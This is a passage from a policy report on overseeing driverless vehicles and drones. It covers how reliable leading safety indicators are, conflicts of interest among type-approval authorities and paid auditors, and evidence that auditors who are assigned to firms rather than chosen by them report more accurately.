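| Driverless taxi | Wrong answers by remote assistants, per 1,000 test questions | Injury crashes, per million miles |
| Delivery drone | Link losses longer than ten seconds, per 1,000 flights | Collisions, per 100,000 flights |

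According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission's October 2026 paper, described earlier, tested two leading indicators on data from SHRP2, a large American study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving. The better indicator, distance to the vehicle ahead, scored 0.883, which means it ranks a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving 88% of the time.

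This score is less impressive than it sounds. Cars that are about to collide are usually close together, so part of the score may simply reflect that closeness. Crashes are also very rare. At that score, a typical warning threshold might catch 80% of crashes and wrongly flag 20% of normal driving. If one stretch in 100,000 ends in a crash, there would be 25,000 false warnings for every correct one. The indicator may still be useful for following a whole fleet from month to month, but a controller could not use it to decide which car to stop. The Commission plans to test further datasets and data from the field.

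A company can also improve a leading indicator without improving safety, for example by discouraging staff from recording near misses. An auditor should check after a year whether the sites with the worst leading indicators also had the most harm. If they didn't, the company is probably measuring the wrong thing. A proposal for the UN's draft guidance, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would refer makers to several existing documents on metrics without settling which indicators to use.

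### Who audits, and who pays

Type-approval authorities have the legal power under UN Regulation No. 185 to refuse a vehicle whose safety case is weak. But they have a conflict of interest, because a manufacturer can often choose which country's authority to use, and a strict authority may lose fees and annoy its own car industry. European authorities approved Volkswagen's diesel cars for years without finding the software that cheated emissions tests. Researchers in West Virginia exposed the problem by measuring exhaust on the road.

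Checks are also weak in some more ordinary approvals. An analysis summarised by GlobalAutoRegs found that authorities had issued type approvals for vans and lorries to organisations that neither made vehicles nor represented a maker. It proposes a procedure for checking the qualifications of experts at technical services, which carry out tests for the authorities.

One proposal at the UN would require the same authority to issue both a maker's management-system certificates and its vehicle approvals. This would stop a maker from getting a certificate from a lenient authority and using it elsewhere. Carmakers and suppliers object that the same management system would then need two or three separate approvals. A reasonable compromise would let authorities accept each other's certificates, but only with the full audit report attached.

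Accredited bodies, such as the notified bodies that assess medical devices, see products from many makers and often know more than a government office. A public authority checks their competence. But the maker chooses the body and pays it, and the PIP case shows how little an auditor may look for when the company it audits is paying. These bodies also have some influence over how the rules develop. The TÜV Association, which represents testing companies, and OICA, which represents carmakers, are joint secretaries of the UN workshop on implementing No. 185. Governments chair the workshop and the secretaries' role is administrative, so the influence is probably modest.

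Auditors whom a company hires voluntarily can start quickly and get good access. In the United States, where no federal rule requires a safety-case review, they may be the only outsiders who see the evidence. But the client can choose the scope, the standard and what to publish, and a company that helps write a standard is likely to do well against it. TÜV SÜD had already reviewed Waymo's work with emergency services in December 2024. When Waymo (2024) announced that review, it quoted its head of safety best practices as saying that the company had spent years "informing industry best practices". An audit is more credible if the auditor chose the sample, published the failures and was free to report a danger to the regulator.

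Regulators do not depend on the company for fees and can demand documents, but they are often short of specialists, and political priorities change. NHTSA has withdrawn AV STEP, its proposed voluntary evaluation programme for automated vehicles, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). NHTSA has more influence when a company needs an exemption. For example, Zoox may run 2,500 vehicles for two years under enhanced federal oversight, according to Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*. A regulator that relies on the company's staff can also take on the company's conflict of interest. The FAA, for example, delegated much of the certification work on the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing employees.

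There is good evidence that changing who chooses and pays auditors can make their reports more accurate. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues described an experiment with pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each factory hired its own auditor. For a randomly chosen group, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. False reports that a factory met the pollution limit fell by about 80%, and the factories reduced their pollution. A regulator could do the same for driverless fleets or surgical robots by assigning the auditors itself, paying them from a levy on every operator and sending a second team to repeat some of the drills.
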